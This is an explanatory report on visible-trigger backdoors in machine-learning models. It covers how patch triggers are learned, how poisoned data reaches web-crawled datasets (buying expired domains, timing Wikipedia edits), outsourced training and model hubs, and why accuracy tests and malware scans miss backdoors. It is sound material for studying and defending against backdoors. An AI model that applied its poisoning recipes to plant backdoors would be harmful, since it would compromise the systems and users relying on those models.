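# Visible Trigger Backdoors in Machine Learning: How They Work, How Easily They Are Detected, and Whether They Are Practical

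## What a visible trigger backdoor is

A visible trigger backdoor makes a machine learning model give an answer chosen by an attacker whenever the input contains a pattern that a person could see. In the standard example, from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a road-sign model recognises ordinary stop signs correctly but reports a speed limit when a stop sign has a yellow Post-it note on it.

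Most of the models in this literature are image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Training adjusts a model's weights, which are millions of numbers, until its answers match the labels on a large set of example pictures. Any regularity that helps with the match can end up in the weights. A backdoor is a hidden rule that somebody planted in the weights to change the model's output when a trigger is present and leave it otherwise normal. The trigger is the pattern that activates the rule (here, the yellow note), and the target label is the answer the attacker wants (here, "speed limit").

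Many papers call the same thing a trojan. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) requires a trojan's trigger to be rare in normal use, since a common one would harm the model's ordinary performance and make its users suspicious.

### The patch formula, and how researchers measure a backdoor

The simplest trigger for a digital image is a patch, a small block of pixels that replaces whatever was there before. Write x for the original image and d for the pattern. The mask, m, is a grid the same size as the image, with a 1 at every pixel the patch covers and a 0 everywhere else. The triggered image x′ is then

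x′ = m · d + (1 − m) · x

where the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Under the patch, m is 1, the second term vanishes and the pixel comes from the pattern. Outside it, m is 0 and the original pixel stays. A 3 × 3 patch on a 32 × 32 image changes 9 pixels out of 1,024.

Mask values between 0 and 1 give a faint overlay instead of a patch. At m = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern of brightness 250 becomes 130. Defenders also use the formula. *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense* (2022) starts with a suspect model and searches for the m and d that would trigger its backdoor. The formula only roughly describes a real note on a real sign, because the note's pixels change with distance, angle and light.

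Three numbers describe an attack. The first is the poison rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added. For example, 500 altered pictures in a set of 50,000 make a rate of 1 per cent. Not all papers calculate the rate the same way. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides by the size of the original set. If the attacker adds poisoned copies, the set grows, so a rate of 10 per cent by this method means that one eleventh of the training examples are poisoned.

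The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs to which the model gives the target label. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, published in 2019, counts only test pictures that do not already belong to the target class, while the formula from Abbasi and colleagues counts all test pictures. On a test set with ten equal classes, a model with no backdoor that classified every picture correctly would score 10 per cent under the Abbasi formula, because a tenth of the pictures belong to the target class.

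Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger, and attackers need to keep it high. Gu and colleagues imagine a customer who keeps some test data private and accepts a model only if it scores above an agreed mark. That data contains no triggers, so a backdoored model can pass. Their model with a yellow-square backdoor scored 89.3 per cent on clean signs, against 90.0 for a model trained without a backdoor. An accuracy test therefore gives the customer almost no evidence about whether a backdoor is there.

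### How it differs from an adversarial example

Stickers on a stop sign can also fool a model that has no backdoor. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) took a classifier that had not been tampered with and computed a set of black and white stickers that made it classify the sign as "Speed Limit 45". Their algorithm adjusted the pattern until it worked across many views of the sign. The stickers then succeeded in every laboratory picture and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. An input altered so that an untampered model gets it wrong is called an adversarial example.

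An adversarial input and a backdoor trigger can look alike in a photograph, such as a stop sign with something stuck to it, but they work for different reasons. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". The attacker has to find a pattern that exploits a weakness already in the model, which usually means studying its weights or sending it many queries. With a backdoor, the attacker first picks a pattern, such as a yellow square or a picture of a flower, and then arranges for the model to respond to it. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey *Backdoor Learning* that the attacker therefore does the work during training and can use the trigger on the deployed model without further effort.

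To get that convenience, the attacker needs some control over how the model is made. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. This seems slightly too strong, because Li and colleagues describe backdoors whose trigger is already part of the scene, such as a racing stripe on a car, and these activate without anyone tampering with the input.

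Defenses against adversarial examples do not protect a model from backdoors. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which training a model to withstand adversarial examples could raise the risk from backdoors. Research on adversarial examples also gives reason for caution about laboratory results on backdoors. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, from 2024, tested published adversarial attacks on the sign-recognition systems in commercial products. Some worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but overall success was much lower than academic results had suggested. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly have a form of spatial memory for signs, which research classifiers lack. The study did not test backdoors, but the early backdoor work on road signs also used models that researchers had built themselves, so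 its success rates should not be read as rates for cars on the road.

### Three routes in

Attackers commonly plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, according to the 2026 paper *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*. The paper lists controlling the training procedure and directly changing a finished model as more demanding alternatives.

An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data by adding altered examples to a dataset that someone else will train on, such as a free one on the internet. The attacker takes no further part in the training. If the altered examples have the wrong label, the attack is called dirty-label poisoning. For example, the attacker might add a yellow square to pictures of stop signs and label them "speed limit". The square is the only feature of those pictures that predicts the label, so the model learns to rely on it.

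In clean-label poisoning, the attacker keeps the correct labels. The attacker puts the square on pictures that really show speed limit signs, so a reviewer who checks each picture against its label finds nothing wrong. However, the model is less likely to learn the square, because the sign is already enough to predict the label. NIST observes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, and Li and colleagues observe that they tend to work less well.

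Sources define clean-label poisoning in two ways that mostly coincide. NIST defines it as poisoning in which the attacker has no control over labels, as when people submit files to a malware service and antivirus software labels them. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* defines it as poisoning in which every poisoned example looks correctly labelled to a human, which an attacker might want even with full control of the labels. Under either definition, the distinction between clean-label and dirty-label attacks matters when reading test results. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that the vast majority had tested only against dirty-label attacks, which leave a visible mismatch between example and label for a defender to find.

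A dishonest trainer has more freedom. Training is expensive, so many users hand the job to a cloud company or start from a model someone else has trained. In the version Gu and colleagues describe, the user specifies the network's architecture and the trainer returns the weights. The trainer may poison the data, change the settings of the training algorithm, or set some weights by hand. If the user supplied the data, the user's own copy stays clean, so inspecting it won't reveal the attack. Malicious training code, which Abad and colleagues list separately, gives its author much the same control.

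Finally, someone can alter the weights of a finished model, either before publishing it or while it is in a computer's memory. Li and colleagues report an attack that flipped only 84 of the 88 million bits in an image classifier's stored weights. Such an attack need not leave any sign in the original training data.

### Two meanings of "visible"

A trigger can be called visible because a person could see it in the input, or because they would find it odd. This report uses the first meaning, whether or not the trigger would look suspicious. It therefore counts both a white square in the corner of a holiday photograph, which is clearly out of place, and a pair of sunglasses, which most people would not find unusual. Researchers have used sunglasses as a trigger against face recognition.

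The literature often conflates whether a trigger can be seen with whether it raises suspicion. In their formal definitions, Li and colleagues count an attack as visible if a person or a machine could detect the altered image as malicious. Sunglasses that nobody suspects would then be "invisible", even though they are in plain view. Elsewhere, the same survey defines an invisible trigger as one that leaves the image indistinguishable from the original, which would make the sunglasses visible.

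In *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) score triggers separately on visibility and on compatibility, meaning whether the pattern fits the rest of the picture. The usual square patch and a red flower next to a dog are both visible, but only the flower is compatible. They also point out that researchers tend to judge a trigger by comparing the altered picture with the original, which much of the earlier work had not recognized as a problem. A real inspector never has the original and has to decide from one picture whether anything looks wrong.

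Whether a visible trigger looks suspicious depends largely on context. Sunglasses are unremarkable in a beach photograph but out of place in a passport picture. Eykholt and colleagues relied on the same effect when they shaped their adversarial stickers like graffiti, which people expect on road signs and ignore. An ordinary-looking trigger has a drawback for the attacker, which follows from NIST's condition about rarity. Many people wear sunglasses, so a backdoor that responds to any pair will activate by accident, and users find out about the backdoor through such accidents.

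Visible triggers are still used alongside faint ones, partly for physical reasons. Wang and colleagues point out that faint patterns tend not to survive blurring, compression or being photographed. A trigger that has to work through a camera needs to be strong enough for the camera to pick up.

### Where a defender can look

A defender can search the training data, the trained model, or the inputs that arrive while the model is in use. The choice depends mostly on which of these the defender can access.

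A data filter looks for poisoned examples in the training set. To use one, a defender needs access to the data the model will train on and the ability to remove examples from it. Some related methods set suspicious examples aside during training, so they also require control of the training run. Neither approach helps someone who has downloaded a finished model.

A model scan examines a trained model for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger. It usually requires the model's weights, and often a small set of examples that the defender knows are clean. Abad and colleagues describe access to such a set as a standard assumption in the literature. This is a significant assumption, because a company that could easily gather trustworthy data would have less need to use data from others.

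An input check looks for triggers in individual inputs and can work with less access to the model than other defenses need. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) sorts defenders by their access. A white-box defender sees the weights and perhaps the training data, a grey-box defender has some of this access, and a black-box defender can only send inputs and read the answers. The paper's own black-box method paints over one region of a picture at a time and watches whether the model's answer changes. The drawback of input checks is that they must run for as long as the model is in use, and each one delays an answer.

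How the backdoor got in limits these options. Someone who trains on a downloaded dataset can look in all three places, as Li and colleagues set out. Someone who outsourced the training has the model and the inputs, and someone who rents access to a model over the internet has only the inputs and outputs. Abad and colleagues count nearly 60 per cent of defences as acting after training and about a third during it, while methods that clean the data beforehand are rare.

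Detectors will make mistakes wherever the defender uses them. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples, backdoored models or triggered inputs that a detector correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean ones that it wrongly flags. Most detectors give each item a score and flag everything above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Because poisoned items are scarce, even a filter with a low false positive rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a filter with a true positive rate of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent checks the 50,000 training pictures, of which 500 are poisoned. It flags 475 poisoned pictures and 2,475 clean ones, so about five in six of its alarms are false. This may be tolerable for a data filter, since the defender loses some good pictures and trains on the rest. An input check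 on a car has less room for error, because even a 1 per cent false positive rate would mean a false alarm at one in every hundred ordinary signs.

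## How a model learns a visible trigger

Ordinary training on a poisoned dataset is enough to produce a backdoored model. The training algorithm treats poisoned examples the same way as the others. If the poisoned examples are stop signs with a yellow square, labeled "speed limit", the model learns to give that label to such signs because doing so fits its training data.

### Clean and poisoned examples share one loss

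The loss measures how far a model's answers are from the labels, and training adjusts the weights to make the total over all examples as small as possible. In a 2023 study of trigger characteristics, separate from the 2025 review of defences, Abad and colleagues write the total for a poisoned dataset as two sums:

total loss = Σ L(F(x), y) + Σ L(F(x′), t)

The first sum runs over the clean pictures x with their labels y, and the second over the triggered pictures x′ with the target label t. F is the model, and L is the loss on one picture. Most classifiers use cross-entropy for L, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the label.

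Suppose 500 of 50,000 training pictures are stop signs with a yellow square and the label "speed limit". A half-trained model that ignores the square might give that label a probability of 1 per cent, so each one adds about 4.6 to the loss. If each clean picture adds 0.1, the poisoned pictures make up 1 per cent of the data but almost a third of the total loss. The model can remove nearly all of that third by learning one rule about yellow squares. The rule has no effect on pictures without a square, so the loss from clean pictures barely changes.

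### The trigger is a shortcut

That rule is also easy to learn because a digital patch looks much the same in every picture, while stop signs vary with angle, light and distance. Researchers use the term "shortcut learning" when a model relies on a simple cue that happens to predict the label. This also happens without an attacker. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), a study of models that process computer code, describes natural backdoors as shortcuts that a model learns from clean but biased data.

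Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a trigger is just another feature of the data, and that nobody can tell it from a natural one without making assumptions about the data or the attack. To create a backdoor, they pasted hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and kept the correct labels. Models trained on the altered data leaned towards "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. A tennis ball worked as a trigger for the "tennis ball" class without any poisoning.

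Researchers have defined a feature's strength as how much the model's output on pictures with that feature changes when the training set gains one more example of it. To measure this, they put a small red square on 1 per cent of the training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of thumbnail photographs in ten classes, and trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of this set. As the number of poisoned examples rose, the models' outputs on pictures with the square moved steadily towards the target label, while their outputs on clean pictures did not change.

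Models also tend to learn the trigger early. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned a tenth of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the loss on clean and poisoned examples separately. The poisoned loss fell faster in all nine cases, and in six it was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training data). It fell faster for stronger attacks. The paper treats this as a weakness that attackers cannot easily avoid, because a trigger has to be easy to learn to work.

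Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, added a two-layer branch to a classifier, running directly from the picture to the final decision, and averaged the outputs of the two branches during training. In the early epochs, the small branch had a higher attack success rate and lower clean accuracy than the deeper one. After one epoch, it already grouped most poisoned pictures into a tight cluster, while the deeper branch still scattered them, often near their true classes. This fits the shortcut explanation, since a model needs only a few neurons to recognize a fixed pattern but many more to recognize ordinary objects.

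However, learning speed does not perfectly separate poisoned examples from clean ones. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that some clean examples have as low a loss as poisoned ones at the end of training, so no fixed loss threshold can divide the dataset precisely.

### Clean examples can strengthen the backdoor

A model can learn to link the trigger to the target label only if the training data rule out other explanations for the label. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* using MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. They took a network that could already read digits and trained it further on 500 poisoned pictures of digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the bottom right corner and the label 7. The other training pictures were correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. There were no unpatched digits from 0 to 4, so the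 network could fit the data by labelling all of those digits 7, with or without the patch.

When the researchers put the patch on test pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified only 9.8 per cent of them as 7. The figure rose to 60.5 per cent after they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 to the training data. In the added data, a 3 without the patch was labelled 3, so the patch became the best predictor of the label 7. Adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the figure to 6.2 per cent, so the increase was not due to the amount of clean data.

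Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model of the effect. The share of the planted behaviour that the trained model shows when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the pull of the original model, which resists new associations with the task (a) and with the trigger (c). With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. The researchers call this a simplified hypothesis, and it does not explain why a large enough number of poisoned examples sometimes works without any clean ones.

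In most dirty-label attacks, the dataset already provides the contrast because it still includes many stop signs that have no square and are labeled "stop". A developer therefore cannot rely on adding more clean data of the same kind to make a poisoned dataset safe.

### Why a clean validation set cannot reveal it

A backdoored model can pass an accuracy test if the validation set, the labelled examples kept back for the test, contains no triggers, because the test then measures only the first of the two sums. A larger validation set without triggers measures clean accuracy more precisely but doesn't test the trigger. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) notes that training accuracy doesn't reveal the backdoor either, because a backdoored model also has low error on the corrupted training set.

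Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated how poisoning affects clean accuracy in a simplified model, a single artificial neuron that separates two classes. When an attacker poisons a small fraction π of one class, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π², because the poison shifts the margins of the two clean classes by opposite amounts and, to a first approximation, the gains and losses cancel.

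Measurements on real datasets support this, both for neural networks and for other classifiers. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested several kinds of classifier on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Attack success rates ranged from 96.7 to 100 per cent. The largest fall in clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 3.3 percentage points, for a linear model with a fifth of its training data poisoned. A customer could notice a fall of that size only by comparing the model with an honestly trained one, which customers who outsource training usually do not have.

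### The BadNets experiments

Gu and colleagues demonstrated most of these points in 2017, with models that are small by today's standards. Their first experiments used MNIST and a network that was 99.5 per cent accurate. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original pictures. They copied some of the training pictures, added the trigger and a false label to each copy, put the copies in the training set, and retrained the network.

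Gu and colleagues tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the backdoor, and sometimes slightly lower. The backdoored networks gave the attacker's label for at least 99.91 per cent of triggered digits. In a harder version, the network was trained to label every triggered digit as one higher, so that a 3 became a 4, and it did so more than 99 per cent of the time. Some of the attacks worked only after Gu and colleagues changed the training settings, which a dishonest trainer can do but someone who only supplies data cannot, so not all of the results apply to poisoned datasets.

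The road-sign experiments used 8,612 pictures of US signs in three groups: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Gu and colleagues pasted them onto the signs digitally and scaled them to fit. The three backdoored models misread 90.3, 94.2 and 93.7 per cent of triggered stop signs as speed limits. (They also photographed one real sign with a note on it.)

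Average clean accuracy stayed close to the honest model's 90.0 per cent, but accuracy on some classes changed more. The model with the bomb trigger classified 76.3 per cent of clean speed limit signs correctly, against 88.3 per cent for the honest model. A customer who checked each class separately might have questioned this drop, but again only with an honest model for comparison.

Filters in a network's first layer pick out small local patterns, and Gu and colleagues also found that some of these filters in the digit networks responded specifically to the trigger. The road-sign networks had no such filters, possibly because signs and stickers appear at many sizes and angles. But near the end of the road-sign network, three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present.

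Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues found something similar in vision transformers, a newer design that divides a picture into tiles and passes information between them (*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, 2026). They recorded a model's internal activity on pairs of pictures with and without the trigger, and averaged the differences to get a direction in the space of the model's internal values. When they removed this direction from the weights of 33 backdoored models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7 to 6.7 per cent, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8 to 82.0 per cent. This is good evidence that the backdoor depends on a small, separable part of the model. Finding the direction this way requires knowing the trigger, so the method isn't a practical defence.

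### What makes a trigger easy or hard to learn

Early papers used such different patches, datasets and networks that their results were hard to compare. Abad and colleagues tried to fix this by training, by their count, 11,120 backdoored models, 10,800 with square patches and 320 with subtler triggers that alter the whole picture. They varied the poison rate and the patch's size, position and colour across three datasets and four standard network designs. The largest patch had sides 8 per cent as long as the picture's, so it covered 0.64 per cent of the area.

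The size of the patch mattered more than the poison rate. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a modest increase in size took the attack success rate of a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, from 40 per cent to over 90. With the largest patches, the poison rate made little difference. (The study's success rates count all test pictures, so about 10 per cent on a ten-class dataset means that the backdoor did not work.)

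A larger patch is easier for a model to learn but also easier for a person to see. The two subtler triggers in the study were less successful. At the highest poison rate, one reached at most 90 per cent success and the other 59 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for patches. At the lowest rate, they reached 50 and 12 per cent. An attacker who wants a fainter trigger therefore has to poison more data, which gives a data filter more poisoned examples to find.

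*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) tested patches of different sizes on a driving model that learns by copying recorded actions. The trigger's effect levelled off as the patch grew, so beyond a certain size, enlarging it only made discovery more likely.

Seddik and Seddik use a single-neuron model to derive how trigger strength must change with the poison rate, π. If the neuron can only weight fixed features, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2), so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can learn a new feature, the required strength grows as π^(−1/4), and the same attacker needs a trigger only about three times as strong. The learned feature acts as a trigger detector whose response grows with the square of the trigger's strength. Modern networks are useful largely because they learn their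 own features, but on this account that also makes them easier to backdoor. The exact exponents are less certain than the direction of the result, because most of the tests used artificial data with the same averages and spread as real pictures.

A stronger trigger in training does not always help the attacker, though. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) varied the trigger's strength in the training data but kept it fixed in the test pictures. In a ResNet trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, attack success rose to a peak and then fell, and clean accuracy went up. Their explanation is that a very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to fit that the model needs to give the trigger very little weight, so the weaker trigger in the test pictures has too little effect to change the answer. This is compatible with Seddik and Seddik's result, which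 assumes the same trigger strength in training and in use.

### Where the patches failed

Many of the patches in the 2023 study did not work. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of everyday objects and animals, corner patches mostly had success rates near zero, while central patches worked much better. Abad and colleagues suggest this is because the objects in the images are often off-centre. Off-centre objects might explain why a central patch barely reduces clean accuracy, but they don't really explain why the models failed to learn a corner patch.

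A black patch in the corner of an MNIST image had little effect because the background there is already black. Small patches in the middle of MNIST images also failed, because they overlapped the digit. No position or colour worked best in every case, so a defender cannot narrow the search to, for example, bright squares in corners.

AlexNet, an older network design, resisted the patches most. The researchers drew heat maps of the regions that most influenced each answer. When a patch was present, the influence shifted to it in the other three designs but stayed spread across the whole picture in AlexNet. The researchers suspect that AlexNet's smaller capacity and its use of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, contribute to its resistance, but they are not sure. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) also found training settings that produced models with high accuracy on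 clean data and good resistance to backdoors, so poisoning a dataset does not guarantee a working backdoor.

### Small datasets and pretrained models

Much of this evidence comes from small pictures in ten or fewer classes, and it is hard to say which way that biases the results. The TinyImageNet failures suggest that a patch can be harder to learn in more varied pictures. Clean accuracy may also fall more on such pictures, since the largest drop in the 2023 study, about two percentage points, was for the strongest network on TinyImageNet. But poison rates from small datasets may overstate the rate an attacker needs on a large one. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that for language models the number of poisoned examples needed hardly grew with the size of the dataset. If image models behave the same way, the necessary poison rate falls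 as the dataset grows.

Developers usually adapt an image model that someone has already trained on a large dataset instead of training one from scratch. This is called transfer learning, and it seems to offer some protection when the original model is clean and the new data are poisoned. Abad and colleagues used this method, retraining only some layers of each network, and concluded that backdoors are easier to plant when a model trains from scratch. AlexNet hardly learned the trigger when nearly all of its layers were fixed. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) compared two models trained on the same data, with 100 poisoned pictures, and found a much lower risk for the one that started from clean ImageNet training, especially early on. This is probably because a model that already has good features for recognising objects gains less from learning a shortcut.

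A backdoor in the original model can also survive retraining on clean data. Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining the final layers of a backdoored US sign model to recognise five groups of Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9 per cent on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7 per cent scored by a model adapted from a clean original. With the trigger sticker present, its accuracy fell to 61.6 per cent. The other model's accuracy fell to 70.2 per cent, so the sticker itself accounts for a small part of the drop. The neurons that had responded to the trigger in the US model still did so in the Swedish one, because retraining had not changed those layers.

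This time the trigger lowered accuracy in general instead of producing one chosen label. The BadNets abstract gives a larger average fall, 25 per cent, but that was after Gu and colleagues had also amplified the trigger neurons by hand. The amplification lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3 per cent.

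## How poisoned data and models could enter real systems

In most laboratory experiments, the researchers poisoned the training data themselves and later pasted the trigger onto the test pictures. An attacker on a real system has to get poisoned data or a poisoned model into the product from outside, and then get the trigger to the running model, perhaps months later and through somebody else's camera. Many systems are open to only one of these steps.

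Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that a vast literature assumed the attacker could modify the training data. They found two ways an outsider could place chosen examples in the large datasets that developers download from the web.

### Web-crawled datasets

Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, because storage costs, privacy and copyright make the pictures hard to distribute. LAION-400M, for instance, lists about 400 million addresses with a caption for each. Anyone who wants to train on it downloads the pictures from the original websites, sometimes years after the maintainers made the list. If a website's domain name expires, someone else can buy it and choose which pictures later downloaders receive. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and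 the downloader see different content at the same address.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examines which domains had expired and what they cost. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. The table gives the paper's figures for a budget of $1,000.

| Dataset | Year | Data on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
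|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed. But COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, because collecting it took nearly a year and some of the domains collected first had expired by then.

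An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download the dataset. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90 per cent of the dataset's pictures on their domains and made few unrelated requests to those domains. More than 800 downloads met this standard.

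The attacker cannot change the captions, which are part of the published list. Carlini and colleagues tested whether this would stop an attack by training a model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent. The model misclassified a picture they had chosen in 60 per cent of trials. They also tried to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Neither test used a trigger, so the results don't show that a patch backdoor would work at such a low rate. However, the paper cites earlier work in which 0.001 per cent was enough for certain attacks, including backdoors.

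The other route, frontrunning, applies to datasets made from periodic snapshots of pages that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever is on the page when it is taken. Because the snapshots follow a regular schedule and order, Carlini and colleagues could predict when most articles would be saved to within about half an hour. From this and the time editors had taken to reverse past edits, they estimated that an attacker could poison the saved copies of 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia articles. They were cautious about the timing but did not account for limits on editing and bans on IP addresses, which would probably keep a real attacker below that figure. This route matters mostly for language models. According to Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, fewer than 300 poisoned files can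 mislead such models.

Dataset builders already run routine checks, but mainly to improve quality. Deduplication removes repeated pictures so that training isn't wasted on them. It would catch one poisoned picture submitted a thousand times, but it is not designed to detect a small square shared by a thousand different photographs. Caption-matching filters use a model to score how well each picture fits its text, then drop the poor matches. A stop sign captioned "speed limit" might fail this test, while a clean-label example would pass because its caption is correct. If the maintainers ran the filter when they built the list, it cannot catch a picture that a domain's new owner swaps in later, unless the downloader runs it again.

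### What dataset maintainers changed

Cryptographic hashes can defend directly against split-view poisoning. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one pixel. If the maintainer publishes a hash for every picture, downloaders can discard any picture that no longer matches its hash. Two of the ten datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but nearly all the download scripts in use did not check them.

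After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, added hashes of the image contents. The researchers also wrote an optional check for img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. But three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

Enforcing the check on CC3M would also discard about 60 per cent of the available pictures. Of the 3.3 million in the dataset's 2018 download, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Nearly all the mismatched pictures were presumably harmless, since websites resize, crop and recompress pictures all the time. COYO-700M uses a looser hash that tolerates small changes, but an attacker can make an altered picture that still passes.

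For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed taking the snapshot in random order over 24 hours, which they calculated would protect 89.5 per cent of articles from a randomly timed edit. They also suggested delaying each snapshot's release and applying any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability.

A hash protects only against changes made after it was computed. If the page was already poisoned when the maintainer first visited, the poisoned content gets a valid hash. A general web crawl has no trusted original to compare with. For such data, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, recommends vetting sources and keeping provenance records, which document where each item came from. These records help a developer remove everything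 from a source that turns out to be bad, but they don't reveal which sources are bad.

### Crowdsourced data and labels

If a project accepts public contributions, an attacker may need only an ordinary account to poison its data. NIST describes a case at VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Somebody submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform, and the family was misclassified as a result. The attack involved no trigger, but it shows that this kind of access is realistic.

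People who label data also have access to it. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. One reported that staff at a partner company felt threatened by automation and would "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort". The usual protection is to have several people label each picture and compare their answers. If the workers are independent, this catches carelessness and a lone saboteur, but not clean-label poisoning. To plant a patch trigger, a labeler would also need a way to alter or upload pictures.

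*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) identifies 29 data integrity issues among the security issues that developers had reported in AI projects. Some reports described training data contaminated with harmful content, and one warned that untrusted machines might tamper with a project's data. Harmful content is visible to anyone who reads the data, unlike clean-label poisoning.

### Outsourced training

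A company that trains models for others already has all the access it needs to plant a backdoor, so the main obstacles are its contract and its reputation. Customers seem to rely on these heavily. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* and found that ten built their systems with machine learning services from cloud providers. One said it expected the provider to supply robust algorithms and platforms.

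An accuracy test does not rule out a backdoor, as the BadNets experiments showed. A provenance record might list the data, code and settings used, but the trainer writes the record and could falsify it. The customer could pay for a second training run and compare the weights, but training involves randomness, so the weights can differ even if nobody tampered with either run. NIST cites this randomness as one reason methods for verifying ordinary programs are hard to apply here, and it calls designing models that resist such supply-chain attacks a critical open problem.

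Joint training gives each participant less control. In vertical federated learning, several organisations hold different information about the same people or items and train one model without pooling that information. The 2026 paper *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* re-examined the published attacks under realistic conditions. It concluded that the attacks were difficult to sustain and that both attacks and defences were "far less practical than previously reported". In the more common arrangement, many clients send updates to one shared model. According to NIST, most backdoors planted through these updates fade if the compromised clients do not take part regularly.

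### Downloaded models

Practitioners often start from somebody else's model. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners, of whom 48.1 per cent further trained third-party models on their own data. Only 24.3 per cent said they used no third-party models.

To reach these users, an attacker could publish a model on a hub such as Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets. Uploading is easy, but the attacker must also persuade people to choose that model over better-known ones, or take over the account of a publisher they already trust.

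Established security checks on downloaded models can miss a backdoor. Some model file formats can run code when a user opens the file, so hubs scan for malware. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites a news report of 100 models on Hugging Face that could execute malicious code. But a BadNets-style backdoor consists of ordinary numbers in the weights, which malware scans aren't designed to flag. A checksum confirms that the file is the one the publisher released, and a digital signature confirms who the publisher was. The file passes both checks even if the publisher planted the backdoor or unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

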